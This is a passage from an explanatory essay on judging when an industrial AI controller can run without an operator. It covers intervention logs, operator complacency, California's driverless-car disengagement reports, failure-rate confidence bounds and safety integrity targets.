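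The DMV must still use a good deal of judgement. Before commercial deployment, it must be satisfied that the manufacturer's testing shows no unreasonable risk. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the regulations don't define "unreasonable risk". The DMV can therefore refuse a permit to a manufacturer that has driven the fifty thousand miles required to apply.

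California requires more test miles for certain changes. Covington, a law firm, counts seven kinds of change that require a permit modification, from a different level of automation to different days of operation. To modify a driverless testing permit, the maker of an ordinary light vehicle must have driven at least 25,000 autonomous miles with a driver on board, half the original requirement. The figure for heavy trucks is 250,000. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to start over after a change, but its earlier miles aren't enough for the new conditions.

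### What one plant can borrow

The requirements for good records apply to industrial AI almost unchanged. A plant can log which version of the controller was running, when it was controlling the plant and when it was off. It can also investigate each intervention the way an airplane manufacturer investigates an engine shutdown. The log should include events in which something was wrong but nobody intervened, as the ETOPS list includes engines that lost thrust but kept running. In Yokkaichi, that would mean logging the operators' nervous phone calls and any interlock trips.

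A plant can also copy the FAA's practice of permitting longer diversions step by step. The diversion limit restricts how far a crew may be from help in an emergency. The equivalent for the column would be a limit on how long an operator may take to return to the controls. The plant might first let the operator work elsewhere in the control room, then on other units, and later leave the column unattended overnight. Each step would need its own evidence that the column can stay safe after a fault until the operator returns.

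This evidence is often better measured in events than in months. Airlines that want approval for automatic landing in low visibility count landings, which they first make in better weather. Before a driverless metro opens, its operator runs trains without passengers to try out stops, doors and timetables while fewer people are at risk. A column controller might need to handle a minimum number of start-ups, feed changes and storms, because six months of steady running could include very few of them.

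The fleet requirements don't carry over to a single column, which would need about 57 six-month runs of roughly 4,400 hours each to accumulate 250,000 hours. Airlines around the world operate many nearly identical engines and report the engines' failures, but few other columns, if any, share the equipment, feed and valves of the one in Yokkaichi.

ETOPS also depends on earlier approval of the airplane's design. The airplane has a general airworthiness certificate before an airline starts its 12 months, and the FAA assesses the design for ETOPS separately from the airline. Nothing in the published accounts of the Yokkaichi trial suggests that an outside authority had certified the AI controller in this way. A plant that adopted the 12 months without the design assessment would be leaving out the more demanding requirement.

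Independent protection can reduce how much the plant has to prove. Morikawa and Matsubara describe a separate safety monitor that detects dangerous behaviour and either stops the machine-learning component or substitutes a safe output. If the monitor is sufficiently independent and meets the required safety integrity level (SIL), engineers can treat the component as not safety-related. Interlocks already do a similar job in many plants. Where they do, the operating record mainly has to show that the controller runs the column well and doesn't trip the interlocks too often. This approach doesn't work for hazards that only a watching operator would have caught.

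Schäbe and Braband require the recorded environment to resemble the intended one, but during a supervised run the operator is part of the environment. Once the operator leaves, the controller works in conditions that its record doesn't cover, even if that record contains no interventions. California addresses this problem with a second testing phase, which requires another 50,000 miles without a driver in the car before commercial deployment. During this phase, the manufacturer continuously monitors each vehicle and can't charge passengers. A plant could similarly follow its six supervised months with a trial period in which nobody watches the column full-time, but an operator can still be called back quickly.

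## What does the absence of an intervention tell us?

An empty intervention log can mean that the AI system never needed help. It can also mean that the system needed help and nobody noticed, or that somebody helped and didn't write it down. A simple model separates the first two possibilities.

Let $\lambda$ be the rate of situations that need intervention, meaning that a failure would follow if nobody acted. This is also the rate at which the system would fail if the plant left it alone. Let $d$ be the share of those situations that the supervisor notices and acts on in time, and $u$ the rate of unneeded interventions. If operators log everything they do, the recorded intervention rate is

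$$r = d\lambda + u$$

A plant that withdraws its operators will be subject to $\lambda$, but its log contains only $r$. Suppose two plants run AI controllers, and a failure means a batch of off-specification product, which the laboratory may find only days later.

| Per month | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that need intervention, $\lambda$ | 2 | 10 |
| Share that operators notice and act on, $d$ | 90% | 20% |
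| Unneeded interventions, $u$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Recorded interventions, $r$ | 2 | 2 |
| Missed situations, $(1-d)\lambda$ | 0.2 | 8 |

Operators at both plants log two interventions a month. But plant B's controller requires intervention five times as often as plant A's, and the operators there let through 40 times as many bad batches.

A poor controller can even pass a six-month test more easily than a good one if its operator notices fewer problems. Suppose a controller needs help once a month on average, and these situations follow a Poisson model. An operator who notices 95% of them, and never steps in without need, would record an average of 5.7 interventions in six months. The chance of recording none would be $e^{-5.7}$, or about 0.3%. If the operator noticed only 10%, the chance would be $e^{-0.6}$, or about 55%.

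A much better controller might need help once in 50 months. Its operator also notices 95% of problems, but is nervous and steps in unnecessarily once every five months. This controller has only a 27% chance of a clean run, about half that of the bad controller with the inattentive operator. Missed failures also distort any statistics the plant calculates later, because an upper limit based on the log applies to $d\lambda$ rather than to $\lambda$.

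### Attention after a long quiet period

A low $d$ can result from what psychologists call complacency, when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performance suffers. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have observed this in experts as well as novices, and it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. So $d$ and $\lambda$ aren't independent, because operators have little reason to keep checking a controller that rarely needs help.

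In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then a car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to avoid themselves. The researchers tried reminders to supervise and explicit instructions about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking straight at the object. Some never put their hands on the wheel, and only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed.

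Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to understand that they must act, and that watching the road isn't enough. A plant therefore can't establish $d$ by showing that an operator sat in front of the right screen. The 28% doesn't transfer to a distillation column, where an operator may have many minutes to react instead of a few seconds. But the drivers had only half an hour to become complacent, while a column operator would have six months.

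An older experiment suggests that workload affects how well people monitor automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they describe as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. But when their participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. A plant could therefore assign someone solely to monitor the AI during the trial. This costs more than asking an operator to watch it while running three other units, but sharing the operator's attention in that way is closer to the conditions in which complacency appeared.

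A failure probably doesn't restore an operator's attention for long. In the driving experiment in *How Can I Trust You?*, the trust of 20 participants fell after the automation failed. It had already risen significantly ten seconds after a second failure ended, and it kept rising as the system ran reliably. Trust isn't the same as attention, but an operator who caught a fault in January may be no more watchful by March than before the fault.

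Operators also differ in how often they intervene. *Understanding Is Key* studied rail signallers who worked with real automation. Those who understood it better and trusted it more intervened less often, and seemed more content to leave it unmonitored. Some of that difference may be harmless, because a signaller who understands the automation is less likely to interrupt it needlessly. But a plant could lower its intervention count by changing who is on shift, without changing the controller.

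### Problems that never reach the log

Some harm appears too late for an operator to prevent it. In *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, Panigrahi (2026) describes factory agents that keep acting as conditions move outside those they were trained on. The deviation grows unnoticed and later leads to scrap, downtime or a missed order. Panigrahi co-founded a company that sells software to manufacturers, and he gives no cases or figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose a column controller keeps the product on specification by running a heater harder than necessary, which makes deposits build up faster. Maintenance staff may find the deposits only at the annual shutdown, when the feed or the previous cleaning could also explain them. Operators would have had nothing to react to, so $d$ is close to zero for this kind of harm.

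A plant can reduce this problem by waiting to declare a run clean until the laboratory results, customer complaints and next equipment inspection are in. It would also need to record which product the AI made, or nobody could trace a complaint back to it.

Intervention logs can also miss informal corrections. A control system records when an operator switches to manual, but not when the operator phones the upstream unit to ask for a steadier feed. Similarly, a planner might learn to reword maintenance requests that a software agent tends to misread. The agent then needs regular human help that its log doesn't record.

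*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends structured logs that include the caller, the tool, the inputs, the result and any operator override. Such logs would capture overrides made through the software, but not the planner's rewording, which happens before the request reaches the agent. Asking operators at the end of each shift whether they did anything to help the AI would be crude, but it would catch some of what the logs miss.

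Monitoring can also fail while the agent keeps running. Du and colleagues warn that an empty error log doesn't establish health if the system that collects errors was down. They want agents that investigate faults to distinguish between several situations in which no errors appear: a check that found nothing, an instrument that wasn't available, a lack of access, and a failure to collect the data. These are recommendations, not trial results. By the same reasoning, if a plant's data recorder was down for 400 hours of a six-month, 4,400-hour run, the plant has evidence for only 4,000 hours and can't tell whether faults occurred in the other 400.

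### Precaution and the six-month clock

An operator who switches the column to manual before a storm may have prevented a failure or may have interrupted a controller that would have coped. There is no evidence to show which, because the controller did not run during the storm. If the plant counts such precautionary interventions, it penalises caution and may make the controller look worse than it is. If it ignores them, the controller can go six months without a counted intervention and never have run during a storm.

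The reset clause also gives operators a reason not to intervene, and that reason grows stronger as the run goes on. Suppose an operator sees the controller move a valve in an odd way and thinks there is a 2% chance of a bad batch. Stepping in on day 3 would erase three days of progress. On day 170 it would erase almost the whole six months, and a manager may already have promised the savings. The risk to the plant is the same on both days, but the operator is under far more pressure to do nothing on day 170. By then, the long quiet period may also have dulled the operator's attention.

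People can also intervene without recording it as an intervention. An operator might log it as a sensor check or planned manual operation, and a manager might accept that description without question. Neither is necessarily dishonest, because what counts as an intervention is debatable.

The Yokkaichi trial shows how hard it is to detect this pressure from outside. The nervous operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI may have had the 30-day requirement in mind, or the system may just have been new to them. Plants don't appear to have published data that would establish how such targets affect operators, but companies that test driverless cars have published years of data on a very similar count.

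### Disengagement reports for driverless cars

California has required companies that test driverless cars to report disengagements since 2014. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. Companies used a California DMV form (2020) to report each vehicle's yearly total of disengagements and its autonomous miles, and to describe the circumstances of the disengagements. The last published reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The reports exclude cars running under commercial deployment permits.

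The DMV says that the disengagement reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people compared them anyway, and companies used them to show progress. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved in 2018, to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles. 9to5Mac compared this with Apple's rate of 871.65, which is almost 10,000 times higher.

Apple had explained most of that gap in a letter to the DMV, which AppleInsider describes. The company told its drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as roadworks or an approaching emergency vehicle. Until June 2018 it reported all these takeovers and every time the software handed control back. From July it reported only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

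| Apple's test cars | Autonomous miles | Reported disengagements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 40,198 by drivers; 36,359 by software | About 3 per mile |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 1 per 2,005 miles |

The reported rate fell by a factor of about 6,000, but this could have happened without any improvement in the cars. On the narrower count, Apple's rate was between five and six times Waymo's. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) points out that each company decided for itself what to report, so even this comparison is doubtful.

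Trends within a single company are no more reliable. Fortune (2021) reports that Apple had one disengagement per 118 miles in 2019 and one per 145 in 2020, and interprets the change as a sign of better technology. But the 2019 rate looks more than 100 times better than Apple's overall 2018 rate of about one per mile, and 17 times worse than its rate for the second half of 2018 alone. Apple may have changed its definition of a disengagement again, or driven harder routes.

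Apple's narrower count may be legitimate. The company disclosed the change, and a regulator should care more about takeovers that might have prevented an accident than about those prompted by a driver's unease at roadworks. In terms of the model, the first count included a very large $u$, which Apple tried to remove from the second. But Apple's own staff decided afterwards which takeovers were important, and they had an obvious interest in the answer. Neither count shows how many problems the drivers missed.

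The rules that California adopted in April 2026 end disengagement reporting. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepts the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and don't necessarily indicate a system failure. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies to submit monthly reports of each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure, with the time, the place and the cause in plain language. Companies can't leave out a failure because a simulation predicts that it would have ended harmlessly.

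Companies must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Hard braking means any braking by the automated system that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 metres per second. Once cars have no driver to take over, companies must also report each time one gets stuck. These measures are a bigger improvement than the narrower definition of a takeover, because they don't depend on whether a supervisor noticed a problem and chose to act.

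The replacement still has weaknesses. Companies decide whether a takeover was a response to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. Misjudging a gap might not count if the system was working as designed. A failure that the test driver doesn't notice won't appear in the takeover reports either. The new duties did not begin until 120 days after the rules took effect, so it is too early to tell how companies will interpret them.

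### How a plant can improve the count

The obvious fix is to count only needed interventions, meaning those that prevented a failure. A nervous operator's unnecessary interventions then don't count against a good controller. But whoever classifies the interventions has a lot of power over the result, as Apple's figures show. The plant should therefore have someone outside the project classify them, such as a process-safety engineer from another unit, who preferably doesn't know how long the current run has lasted. If the engineer can't decide whether an intervention was needed, the plant should count it as needed.

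Replay can help with the decision. Engineers load the conditions just before the intervention into a simulator, leave the AI in control, and see whether a failure follows. A plant that trained its controller on a simulator already has most of the equipment. However, the result is only as reliable as the simulator, and the controller may have learned its mistake from that same simulator. California's approach of logging every event and using replay to help explain events, but never to delete them from the log, seems right.

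Neither step finds the problems that operators missed. To find them, the plant has to audit a sample of decisions that operators left unchanged, using information they didn't have at the time, such as later laboratory results. The plant can estimate $(1-d)\lambda$ from the audit and $d\lambda$ from the needed interventions, which together give estimates of both $\lambda$ and $d$.

Random samples have to be large if misses are rare. Suppose plant B's controller makes 10,000 decisions a month without human intervention, and eight of them lead to bad batches. An auditor who checks 500 at random has a 66% chance of finding none of the eight, and would have to check about 3,100 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Concentrating on periods when the process came close to its limits or the laboratory results drifted takes less work, but a purely targeted audit can't give an unbiased estimate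 of the total number of misses. In office work, there can be few enough decisions to check them all. The invoice system in IDC's example handled only 1,240 exceptions in 90 days.

The plant should also check whether its supervisors are really supervising. Panigrahi proposes tracking how long people spend on the cases an agent refers to them, because very quick approvals suggest they are just clearing a queue. Simple attention checks are easy to get around. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports that drivers defeat steering-wheel sensors by placing objects on the wheel, and an operator could similarly press an "I'm here" button without paying attention.

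Finally, the plant can let operators take over as a precaution without penalty. If an operator takes over because a storm is approaching, the clock pauses and resumes afterwards, and nobody has to justify the decision. The manual hours don't count as exposure, and the storm doesn't count as a condition the controller has handled. If operators take over in every storm for six months, the controller is permitted to run alone only in calm weather. Managers who want a wider permission then have a reason to run the controller through a storm under close supervision.

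These changes make a large difference to the two controllers from the start of this section. If only needed interventions restart the clock, the good controller's chance of passing rises from 27% to 89%, but the bad controller with the inattentive operator still has a 55% chance. If an audit also finds half of the problems the operator missed, and each one restarts the clock, the bad controller's chance falls to about 4%.

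## How much does a clean six months prove?

At 95% confidence, six months without an event rules out only controllers that need intervention more than about six times a year. An event is any situation that needs intervention, whether or not an operator notices it.

### The failure rates that a clean run leaves open

Under the Poisson model, the probability of a clean run of length $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls as the failure rate $\lambda$ rises. At some point a clean run is so unlikely that an engineer can reasonably reject that rate and every rate above it. By convention that point is often a probability of 5%:

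$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3.0}{T}$$

By the rule of three, if a run has no events, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about three divided by the length of the run. Six months of continuous running is 4,380 hours, so the bound for one unit is 3.0/4,380, or about 0.0007 events an hour. That is six a year, or one every 61 days. A plant therefore needs a clean run of about six months to reject an average gap of two months between events.

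The bound depends on the chosen confidence level, rising to 9.2 events a year at 99% and falling to 1.4 at 50%. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study of test mileage for driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, reports that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. A plant therefore learns very little from a supplier's maximum failure rate unless the supplier also gives the confidence level.

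Missed failures weaken the bound further. If supervisors catch only half of them, an empty log is consistent with up to 12 failures a year.

The bound is a worst case, and the true failure rate may be far lower. A controller that fails once a century would be expected to run for six months without a failure, but controllers that fail once or twice a year also do so fairly often.

### What the 95% refers to

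The 95% describes the test rather than the controller. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that it means there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures if the true failure rate were above the bound.

This does not mean that the controller has a 95% chance of being better than the bound, although even specialists sometimes write as if it did. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the required property.

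The chance that a controller with a clean six months is good depends on how many of the controllers tested were good. Suppose a company tries out 1,000 controllers over the years. Of these, 950 are poor and need help just over six times a year, while 50 are good and need it once a year. About 47 of the poor ones will have a clean six months by luck, and so will about 30 of the good ones. Roughly 60% of the controllers that pass are therefore poor, although every one passed a test at 95% confidence. If 950 had been good and 50 poor, fewer than 1% of those that passed would be poor.

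To state the probability that a controller is good, the plant's operators need an estimate of how likely that was before the run. The Bayesian approach updates this prior belief with the operating record. It can give numbers similar to those of the classical approach. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, work through a case in which the classical method requires 4,603 successful trials and the Bayesian method 4,602. But their Bayesian figure uses a uniform prior, which treats every possible probability of failure as equally likely. Operators who have already simulated their controller for months, or who bought it from a supplier with a bad record, start with a different prior.

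Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating the bound as if it were the actual failure rate. A plant that withdraws its operators cares about how the controller will perform afterwards, and the bound doesn't directly answer that. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, a clean run of length $T$ gives this probability of a further clean period of length $s$:

$$P(\text{clean for a further } s) = \frac{T}{T+s}$$

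After six clean months, the chance that the next six will also be clean is 50%, and the chance that the next twelve will be is one in three. These figures are pessimistic, because the prior gives a lot of weight to terrible controllers that no plant would have switched on. A plant with good earlier evidence could justify higher figures. A manager who expects the next year to be clean too is relying mostly on that earlier evidence, which may not have been checked.

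### Poor systems that pass and good ones that fail

The pass probability is the chance that a system with a given true rate has a clean run. The table gives this probability for a single six-month attempt, and the average wait for a first clean six months if the plant restarts the clock after every event.

| True rate of events | Chance of passing at the first attempt | Average wait for a clean six months |
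|---|---|---|
| 12 a year | 0.2% | 33.5 years |
| 6 a year | 5% | 3.2 years |
| 4 a year | 14% | 19 months |
| 2 a year | 37% | 10 months |
| 1 a year | 61% | 8 months |
| 1 in ten years | 95% | 6 months |

A single attempt is good at stopping very poor controllers, since only about one in 400 of those that average one event a month would pass. It is much less useful for judging the controllers a plant is likely to consider after months of simulation and supervised trials, because they probably have at most a few events a year.

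The test can pass a poor system, which statisticians call the consumer's risk, or fail a good one, which they call the producer's risk. Suppose a plant could accept one event a year but not four. The test has a 14% chance of passing a controller that averages four events a year and a 39% chance of failing one that averages a single event a year. Failing a good controller keeps an operator at the column unnecessarily. If the controller makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, the delay also reduces safety, as Kalra and Paddock point out for cars.

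A rule that fails a system at its first event can't keep both risks low unless the good and poor systems are very different. The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of ten, yet the better controller passes 95% of the time and the worse one passes 61% of the time. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, found a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), when they studied whether testing could show that flight-control software was safe enough. A test that rejected a system after a single failure, and was set to reject only 5% of good systems, accepted more than half of the systems that were ten times worse.

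Allowing some failures improves the test but makes it much longer. By the same method, a plant could run a controller for a little over eight years and allow two events, to distinguish one that has an event every ten years from one that has an event every year. This test would fail the better controller 5% of the time and pass the worse one about 1% of the time.

Luck also matters when many sites run the same trial. If 20 plants each try a controller that averages four events a year, two or three should get a clean six months on the first attempt, and a supplier would write about those plants.

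### What "consecutive" does

A rule that requires six consecutive months without human intervention is less strict than it sounds if the plant can restart the count after every intervention, because each restart gives it another chance to pass by luck.

The average wait is easy to derive. Each attempt succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the plant needs $e^{\lambda T}$ attempts on average. An attempt ends at the next event or at the end of the period, whichever comes first, and lasts $(1-e^{-\lambda T})/\lambda$ on average. Multiplying the two gives

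$$\text{expected wait} = \frac{e^{\lambda T}-1}{\lambda}$$

A controller with four events a year would need, on average, about seven attempts of 2.6 months each, or 19 months in total. One with 12 events a year would need about 400 attempts and 33.5 years. Even with unlimited restarts, the test therefore keeps out the very worst systems, since nobody would wait three decades. But a mediocre system can pass if it is retried enough times. The controller with four events a year has a 14% chance of passing at the first attempt, 41% within a year and 74% within two years, even if nobody improves it at all.

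Restarts also undermine the 95% confidence, which applies to a single run with a start date fixed in advance. A controller that averages exactly six events a year has a 5% chance of passing that run. If the plant keeps restarting the test for two years, the chance of a pass rises to 44%. A plant that reports "six clean months, 95% confidence" after a year and a half of failed attempts claims far more than its record supports.

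Littlewood and Wright encountered this problem with the software-based protection system of a nuclear reactor. The utility wanted to show, at 99% confidence, that the system would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands to shut the reactor down. The target could be this modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. Demonstrating this level of reliability takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the system failed during the test, engineers would have to fix the fault, and somebody would have to decide how long the next test should be.

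One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the failure, which may be a sign of poor development or excessive complexity, although it seems cautious because it gives no credit for the demands that the system handled correctly before the failure. Littlewood and Wright note that even a system whose faults were never fixed would eventually pass if the same test were repeated.

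They propose counting the whole record instead. The next test is then longer than the original after an early failure and shorter after a late one. If the first failure comes on the first demand, the repaired system must handle another 6,634 without failing. The requirement falls to 5,635 if the failure comes on demand 1,000, and to 2,033 if it comes on demand 4,602, just before the end of the original test.

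The same approach works for the six-month rule. To support the same bound of six events a year at 95% confidence, a plant would need these totals:

| Events in the whole record | Total exposure needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 months |
| 1 | 9.5 months |
| 2 | 12.6 months |
| 3 | 15.5 months |

Under this rule, a controller that has an event after one month would need 8.5 more clean months, while one that has an event after five months would need 4.5. This seems fairer than resetting both to zero, and it would give operators less reason to avoid intervening late in a run. A controller with 12 events a year would almost certainly never pass, however long the trial ran.

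The approach assumes that repairs don't make the software worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a fix can introduce a new fault but leave this out of their calculation. This omission would be serious for a neural network that engineers retrain after each event.

### How far six months is from a safety target

Safety targets require failure rates far lower than any a single plant can demonstrate in six months. Ladkin calculates how many failure-free hours are needed to show that a function in continuous use meets the maximum failure rate allowed at each safety integrity level (SIL). His figures follow from the rule of three.

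| Dangerous failures per hour, below | Upper limit of | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| $10^{-6}$ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| $10^{-8}$ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years |

At 99% confidence, each figure is about 50% higher. The figures in Annex D of IEC 61508-7 are ten times Ladkin's because the annex uses the lower end of each SIL band. Its table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), requires 3 million hours for SIL 1 at 95% confidence.

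A clean six months gives an upper bound of 0.0007 events an hour, which is 68 times the SIL 1 limit. The comparison is slightly unfair, because most events on a distillation column waste steam or spoil a batch rather than create danger. If fewer than one event in 68 were dangerous, the plant would meet the limit. But a run with no events doesn't show what share of events would be dangerous, so the plant would need another way to establish that.

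Functions that act only on demand are easier to test. For these, Ladkin's table requires 30 demands without failure for SIL 1 and 300 for SIL 2. An engineer with a good simulator could produce 300 demands in an afternoon, while a controller that acts continuously has to accumulate operating hours.

#### Very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli considered a much harder target, a probability of failure of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. That is an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures, or about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies on test, the average wait for one failure would still be 114 years. To show at 95% confidence that the software meets the target, the copies would have to run about three times as long without any failure.

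They assume that each input has the same small probability of causing a failure. They argue that the problem would be even harder if this probability changed over time, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage of the flight.

The paper also examines some possible shortcuts:

- Engineers can fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six experimental programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.
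- Several teams can write separate versions of the program, which then vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, the chance of two failing together would be tiny. But one experiment with 27 versions found far more coincident errors than independence would predict, and showing independence at very low failure rates takes about as long as testing a single program.
- Testers can run the software faster than real time. This works for a system that makes few decisions. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles at least ten inputs a second, so it gains nothing.

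The last shortcut could help with some industrial agents, such as one that issues a single production plan each morning. However, somebody has to check whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it, and there is no obvious correct plan to compare a production plan against.

They conclude that engineers must either accept targets that testing can confirm or stop trying to prove stricter ones by experiment. They call failure rates between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$ an hour "moderate reliability". A clean six months gives a bound just below $10^{-3}$ an hour, at the least reliable end of that range.

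#### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

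That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths occur. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer, which would take the same hundred cars around 500 years.

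These figures assume that every mile carries the same risk and is independent of the others, that the cars don't change during the test, and that the human death rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock consider the last assumption optimistic, since human driving also changes over time. The figures also leave out any evidence from before the road test. When Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) include it in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the 275 million miles becomes anything from 69 million to 476 million, depending on how confident the assessor already was.

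Common outcomes take much less time to test. To show that driverless cars have no more reported crashes than human drivers, the fleet would need only 1.6 million miles without a crash, or about a month of driving. Similarly, six months of operation at a plant can provide some useful evidence about off-specification batches or interlock trips, which might otherwise happen monthly, but almost none about fires.

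Comparing the AI with human operators takes longer than most plant managers would expect, even for common events. Suppose one column has six upsets a year under manual operation and would have 4.8 under the controller, or 20% fewer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the column would have to run for more than 20 years to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement. A plant should therefore compare its controller with its operators on something it can measure continuously, such as steam use or product purity.

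### What the formula assumes

All these calculations rely on the Poisson model's assumptions of a constant failure rate and independent events.

A constant failure rate makes the process memoryless. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that if the average time to the next failure is 1,000 hours now, it will still be 1,000 hours an hour later. The controller is therefore no safer on the last day of a clean run than on the first, although the plant's operators know more about it.

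A constant rate also requires the unchanged software and typical conditions that Schäbe and Braband ask for. Ladkin and Littlewood more strictly require the recorded inputs to follow exactly the same statistical distribution as future inputs. They report that many developers just "put in the numbers" and draw a conclusion, and they think this generally won't work.

Daniels and Tudor go further and argue that such statistics are usually unsuitable for software. Their simplest example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. By the rule of three, that record would have supported an upper bound of less than one failure a year. A constant failure rate describes faults like this one poorly. Schäbe and Braband's argument that varied inputs make software failures look random is more persuasive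 for a column controller, which receives noisy sensor readings all day, than for a program that depends on the calendar.

Events are not independent when one cause produces several of them. Suppose a controller has 12 events a year, three in each of four storms. If the storms arrive at random, the probability that none arrives in six months, leaving the controller with a clean record, is 14%. If the 12 events were independent, the probability of a clean six months would be 0.2%. With storms as the cause, a clean six months supports an upper bound of six storms a year, but no bound on how many events each storm would cause.

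## How should the length of the period be chosen?

Six months without an event support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than six events occur per year on average. A plant that needs to support a different claim needs a different period.

Many drug manufacturers have also relied on a convenient number, believing that three successful batches were enough to validate a new production process. The US Food and Drug Administration admits in *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* that wording in its past guidance helped to spread this idea. The agency sets no minimum number of batches and expects each manufacturer to give a sound rationale for its choice.

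For an industrial AI system, a plant can reach a reasoned number in six steps:

1. State the harm and the highest rate of it that the plant could tolerate.
2. Choose the unit of exposure.
3. Choose the confidence level.
4. Calculate how much exposure the claim needs.
5. Check how likely a good system is to pass.
6. Convert the exposure into calendar time.

### From tolerable harm to hours of operation

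Suppose the harm is a spell of off-specification product from a distillation column. Each spell costs \$20,000, and not needing an operator to watch the controller would save \$120,000 a year. The plant breaks even at six spells a year, so it shouldn't tolerate more than that. For a fire, the tolerable rate would be so low that the fourth step would give a trial lasting centuries, so the plant would have to rely on other evidence.

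The tolerable failure rate also depends on whether anyone checks the output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent that unpredictably fails at one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

Some managers find it easier to state a tolerable chance than a rate. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the US defence department's operational test office, converts one into the other. A howitzer with a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission without failure averages 62.5 hours between failures. By the same formula, a column with a 99% chance of getting through a 12-hour night without an event averages about 1,190 hours between events, or just over seven events a year. Even at 99%, a plant that left the column unattended every night would still have events on three or four nights a year.

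The unit of exposure should match the way the system can fail. ASTM, a standards organisation, lists hours, cycles of use and calendar time among the usual units for reliability tests. Hours suit the column controller because it acts continuously and could go wrong at any moment. Counting its actions instead would make the record sound more impressive without lowering the upper bound on the event rate. If the controller adjusts the valves once a second, it makes about 15.8 million adjustments in six months, but a clean record still gives an upper bound of six events a year.

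In a batch plant, it makes sense to count the period in batches, because each batch either meets its specification or doesn't. If a share $p$ of batches is bad, the chance of $n$ good batches in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are bad, the plant needs 299 good batches in a row. This takes 150 days at two batches a day, but almost three years at two a week. In six months, the slower plant would make only 52 batches. If all were good, they would show at the same confidence only that fewer than 5.6% are bad. The international standard IEC 61123 deals with success ratios such as this one, and its companion, *Reliability testing* (IEC 61124, 2023), covers test plans for constant failure rates.

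The same formula applies to a scheduling agent, with decisions as the unit rather than hours, since the agent may be idle most of the time. But a busy agent could make 299 decisions in two days, all based on the same order book and staff rota. Those decisions aren't independent, and they are weak evidence of how the agent will perform at the end of the quarter, so the plant should also require them to be spread over several weeks.

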